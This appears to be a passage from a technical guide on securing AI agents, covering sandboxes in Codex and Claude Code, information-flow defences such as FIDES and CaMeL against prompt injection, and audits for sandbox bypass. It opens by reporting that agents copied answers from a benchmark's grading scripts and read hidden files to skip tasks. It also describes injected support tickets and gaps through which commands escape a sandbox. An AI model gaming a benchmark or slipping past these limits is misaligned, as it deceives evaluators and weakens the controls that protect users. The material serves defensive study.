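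During development, agents with a shell copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and read the files behind the simulated colleagues instead of talking to them. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the runs they report. *MCPWorld* (2025), an earlier benchmark, deliberately allows agents to take shortcuts through a shell, but warns that shell access can distort comparisons between agents.

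Neither set of office tasks included an attacker, so the scores measure any loss in performance from a typed interface but not the attacks it would prevent. An agent that handles support tickets through eight known operations hardly needs a shell, while a coding agent would be much less useful without one. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where a team can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programs that call typed tools where policy requires a fixed set of operations.

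Offering both typed tools and a shell is a poor compromise for security. In the experiment, adding typed tools to a shell did not detectably improve scores. The typed tools wouldn't restrict the model either, because if `WorkspacePath` rejects a path, the model can pass it to the shell.

### Proofs about the code behind a tool

A typed interface moves trust from the model's text to the developer's code and the libraries it uses. Checking a file's path, for example, is little help if a crafted file can exploit a memory error in the library that reads it.

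Machine-checked proofs can rule out some of these errors, and language models have made them much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs, which feed input to the libraries, exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for the specified inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, adds that a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, and that they apply only to single-threaded programs.

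These proofs make a library safer to call, but they don't establish that a tool builds the right operation. `count_lines_shell` can run without any memory error and still start a second program. The useful property for the third version of the line counter would be this:

```text
for every text t and every state s of the file system:
    WorkspacePath(t) raises an error, or
    its result lies inside the workspace in state s
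```

The function is only a few lines long, so the hard part would be describing the file system precisely, including its symbolic links. This property holds only at the moment of the check, so if another process can change the files, the proof wouldn't remove the need for a handle.

Proofs of what a program computes are possible on a larger scale. Google DeepMind engineers and Gemini agents proved that the encryption code in libsignal, the library behind the Signal messaging app, matches its specification (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). The proof also covers the compiled program, and the agents needed 5.3 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, to connect each instruction to the specification.

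A proof doesn't cover software outside its model. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes running a verified version of the compression library zlib on many generated inputs and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the verified program needs to run. For the line counter, the software outside the model is the Python interpreter, the operating system and `wc`.

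## Limits enforced while the command runs

The developers of a tool built to run any command already know that model output reaches the shell, so an alert about that path is correct but gives them no new information. It is more useful to examine what a command can access once it runs, and the operating system can limit that access regardless of what the model wrote.

### One command inside a sandbox

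A program has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, and the kernel can refuse the call. A sandbox makes the kernel apply stricter rules to one group of processes. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex does this on Linux with bubblewrap and seccomp.

Bubblewrap starts a program in namespaces, which are private views of parts of the system. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex uses Bubblewrap to make the entire file system read-only, then make the workspace folders writable. Bubblewrap can also give the command a network namespace with no connections, where a program can't even look up a domain name. Seccomp filters system calls. If the user permits some network access, seccomp can block the calls that open direct connections, so that traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program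 that relays only permitted connections.

Suppose the model asks to run `wc -l notes.txt > count.txt`, which saves the number of lines in a new file:

1. The agent starts bubblewrap, which sets up the limits and starts a shell with the command.
2. The shell parses the line and opens `count.txt` for writing. The file is in the workspace, so the kernel allows this.
3. The shell starts `wc`, which inherits the limits.
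4. `wc` opens `notes.txt`. The kernel allows this too, because the file limits restrict only writing.
5. `wc` writes the count to `count.txt` and exits.

If the model had written `../count.txt`, step 2 would fail because the parent folder is read-only. It would also fail if the path came from a variable or from a script that the command started, because the kernel checks the file a program actually tries to open.

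On macOS, Codex and Claude Code use Apple's Seatbelt framework. For Windows, InfoQ (2026) describes a version of Codex's sandbox that runs commands under separate user accounts with reduced rights and uses firewall rules to control their network access.

### Defaults in Codex and Claude Code

The two agents have different defaults. The entries for Codex describe local use as of June 2026:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
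|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Where commands can write | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder, folders the user adds and a temporary folder |
| What commands can read | On Linux, the whole file system | Almost the whole computer |
| Network | Off | Each new domain needs approval |
| The agent's own file tools | Inside the sandbox | Outside it, under permission rules |
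| Windows without a Linux layer | Has a sandbox | Has no sandbox |

Both agents keep some files in the workspace read-only. Codex protects Git's data and its own settings, and Claude Code protects its settings, Git's hooks and the shell's startup files. Programs load these files later, so a command that changed them could affect what runs outside the sandbox.

Each sandbox has documented exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a Codex user can approve a command that needs to leave the sandbox, or write rules that let commands with a given prefix run outside it. A full-access mode removes the limits. OpenAI allows its own staff to use only the two restricted modes and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

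Claude Code's sandbox has more exceptions. It covers shell commands, but local tool servers and hooks run with the user's full access. Users can list commands that always run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, the model can retry the command outside, and the user is prompted for approval unless they have already allowed that command. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed.

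Two settings in Claude Code close the last two gaps. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables the retry, and setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. To isolate the tool servers as well, a team has to run the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

### Misuse of what is inside

A sandbox limits which resources a command can reach, but not what the command does with those resources. For example, an agent that can edit a project can insert a fault into its code. If a developer later runs that code outside the sandbox, the code runs with the developer's permissions.

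OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code from an agent can use any files, credentials and network access available in its environment. Claude Code can by default read files that hold credentials, which a command could then send to any permitted website. Anthropic warns that broad permissions, such as one for all of `github.com`, can allow this. Its proxy also relies on the hostname that the command supplies and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so restricting domains doesn't fully prevent such leaks.

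Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's point that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox it never entered. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real credential into requests to approved hosts. This makes the credential much harder to steal, but a command can still send an approved host any request the credential permits.

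*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that isolating tools is not enough without least-privilege permissions and isolation of what the model reads. None of the four open-source agents it examined fully implemented these protections.

### Labels that follow the data

Runtime information-flow control restricts an action according to where the data behind it came from. It uses Denning's lattices, but the agent attaches labels to actual values as it runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, presents one such system, FIDES. In FIDES, each value has an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

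When the agent combines values, the result is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. The model's context, meaning everything it has read so far, has a label too, and each reply inherits it. Before each tool call, the agent checks one or both of these policies, depending on the tool:

```text
trusted action:  the context that produced the call is trusted, and
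                 so is every argument that must be trusted

permitted flow:  every recipient is on the list of people
                 who may read the data
```

The first policy protects actions such as deleting a file. The second protects private data, even if an attacker has influenced the call.

Suppose an agent can read support tickets, which strangers write, and can delete files. Its policy permits a deletion only as a trusted action. In the first case below, the ticket contains a prompt injection:

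| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to | Summarise the newest ticket | Delete the temporary file that the newest ticket names |
| Context before reading | Trusted | Trusted |
| Context after reading | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Call from the model | Delete `notes.txt` | Delete `old.tmp` |
| Did the user want this? | No | Yes |
| Policy check | Refused | Refused |

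The check correctly stops the first deletion, whatever wording the attacker used. It also stops the second, which the user requested, because both calls came from a context that contained a stranger's text. Labels record where data came from but not whether the user would approve of the result.

### How FIDES avoids some refusals

FIDES reduces the number of such refusals by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns an untrusted value, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model, which can read the contents but can't call tools.

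For the second request, the planning model could have the quarantined model extract the file name into a new variable, then request the deletion with that variable. The decision to delete something now comes from a trusted context. If the policy for the argument accepts an untrusted file name, the user's task succeeds, but whoever wrote the ticket chooses the file. If the policy requires a trusted name, the agent still refuses.

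A compromise is to restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. An attacker can still influence the answer, but can't fit instructions into a yes or no. For example, if the user first approved a list of three temporary files, the ticket could determine only which of them the agent deletes.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt-injection attacks. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking. All agents used GPT-4o. The basic agent keeps everything in one context, and the variables-only agent can never look inside a variable:

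| Agent | Attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables only, with policy | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy check reduced the number of successful attacks against FIDES from 21 to zero. Attacks could succeed without it because the planning model can choose to open a variable and read the untrusted text. With the check, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same policies, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger model from the same period. A current model might use the variables better, but it could not complete tasks that the policy forbids, such as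 the many banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

The count of zero successful attacks is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real developer has to decide which fields to trust without knowing where an attack will come from. The researchers also reviewed the benchmark's scoring by hand and excluded some successes. These included attacks that changed the text of an answer but not the agent's actions, so a stranger's ticket could still produce a misleading summary.

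FIDES also assumes that the user, the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not cover a malicious tool server. It doesn't catch bad judgement by the agent either. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It decided from the amount alone that a payment was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had never opened the untrusted subject line.

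### CaMeL and newer systems

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also hides untrusted data from the planning model, but fixes the plan more firmly. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the plan is code and can't depend on what the tools return. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) explains that CaMeL derives permissions from the user's request and enforces policies on the order of operations and the movement of data.

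If the user asks for a file summarising the newest ticket, such a plan has three steps: read the ticket, have a quarantined model summarise it, and save the summary. Text in the ticket can alter the summary but can't add a fourth step. The same restriction means the system can't handle a request to do whatever the ticket asks, because the steps would depend on the ticket's contents.

Kolluri and colleagues report that defences like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that this comparison is unfair because the protected agent has to work without help, while the unprotected one may take any action. In practice, an agent without such a defence asks a person to approve each consequential action. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and asks for approval only when a call fails the policy check. Unlike FIDES, it gives the planning model the policies,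 so the model can look for a plan that complies.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals in total and FIDES needed 36.8, but PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The researchers counted approvals only on completed tasks, so when an agent fails a task that needs many approvals, the failure lowers its approval total.

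PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approval prompts. But if the user endorses an email that contains a prompt injection, the agent treats the attacker's text as trusted from then on. The researchers assumed that people would stop every harmful call, but the evidence on approval fatigue contradicts this.

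*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a system that enforces information-flow policies outside the agent, at a gateway that intercepts calls to tool servers.

### Why a shell is hard to label

AgentDojo's tools read and write known kinds of data, such as emails and transactions, but a shell command can read any file it has access to. Under the rule in FIDES, the label on a tool's result must reflect the labels of everything the tool may have read. If a shell can read one untrusted file, the output of every command becomes untrusted, even if the command never opened that file. This is the same label creep that Sightline halved for an agent's model calls, but here it comes from the tool.

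A sandbox can help by limiting what a command can read. If the kernel allows a command to read only a folder of trusted source code, the agent can mark the output as trusted without knowing what the command did. The default settings of Codex and Claude Code don't enforce this limit.

Labels can block a command that a stranger has influenced, and a sandbox limits the damage if the command runs anyway.

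### Checking that nothing skips the sandbox

Static analysis is useful here because a sandbox protects only the commands that go through it. In this example, `sandbox.run` stands for the function that starts a program under the limits:

```python
def run_command(command):
    return sandbox.run(command)

def run_tests():
    return subprocess.run(["make", "test"])
```

An auditor could mark `sandbox.run` as a barrier and search for taint from the model's reply. The analyser would report nothing, because the second command, `make test`, contains only constants. But that command runs tests that the agent can edit, so code from the model would run without limits.

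The auditor needs a rule about which functions can run instead of which data they receive:

```text
remove sandbox.run from the call graph
for each tool that the model can call:
    if the tool can still reach an operation that starts a program:
        report the path
```

This search finds `run_tests`. It depends on a complete call graph, so the auditor first has to recover the connections that frameworks and tool servers hide. The same search can cover file and network operations, or look for a policy check instead of a sandbox.

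Passing a command through `sandbox.run` doesn't guarantee any limits if the function can fail open, for example by starting the program anyway when bubblewrap is missing. The auditor therefore has to read the function and fix its settings, and the model must not be able to change them.

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, automate much of this for tool servers. Their analyser first lists the effects that a tool's code can have, such as writing a file or using the network, in a summary called a synopsis. In their example, a tool that claims to write a file also sends usage statistics over the network. Its synopsis reveals both effects:

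```text
path     → may affect a file write
content  → may affect a file write
content  → may affect a network write
```

The synopsis can't specify which file the tool will write to, because the path arrives only with the call. An agent whose policy permits writing only in the workspace would therefore have to reject the tool. The developer can fix this by replacing the ordinary write with one from a sandbox library, which checks the path against a policy sent with each call. A second analysis then confirms that no restricted effect happens outside the sandbox library and that the tool's code can't alter the policy before it reaches the library. If the developer protected the file write but not the network write, an agent whose policy forbids sending data would still reject the tool.

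Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable version:

| Protection | Acceptable versions allowed | Unacceptable versions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Synopsis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Synopsis and checked sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In one scenario, the agent published a project that contained a settings file. Publishing it was harmless unless the file held a secret key. The fixed sandbox allowed it with or without a key because its policy couldn't change with the file's contents. The combined approach could hide the file from the publishing command and let it publish the rest of the project.

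Adam and colleagues designed their three test scenarios themselves, so the results can show that the idea works but not how often it would fail. They also supplied the correct policy for each call, which may be the hardest part in practice. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, where a program's effects are harder to determine. The analysis can't cover what happens inside shell commands, so these still need their own sandbox. For a remote server, the agent needs proof that the running program matches the code the analyser examined.

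Static analysis isn't possible for closed-source tools, so *ToolGuardian* (2026) runs them with simulated services and records their effects. This can miss effects that the trial runs didn't trigger.

An auditor can also test a finished system for gaps. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to predict from a control's source code which kinds of action the control can check. Guardscope then runs a fixed set of actions and compares the control's log with a record from the kernel. Any action that appears only in the kernel's record went unchecked. They found that coverage depends mainly on where the control sits. A gateway can read the contents of a tool call but misses whatever doesn't pass through it, while a control in the kernel can observe nearly every action but not the contents. The test actions covered only four of the 15 kinds in their analysis, so their conclusions about the other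 11 are still predictions.
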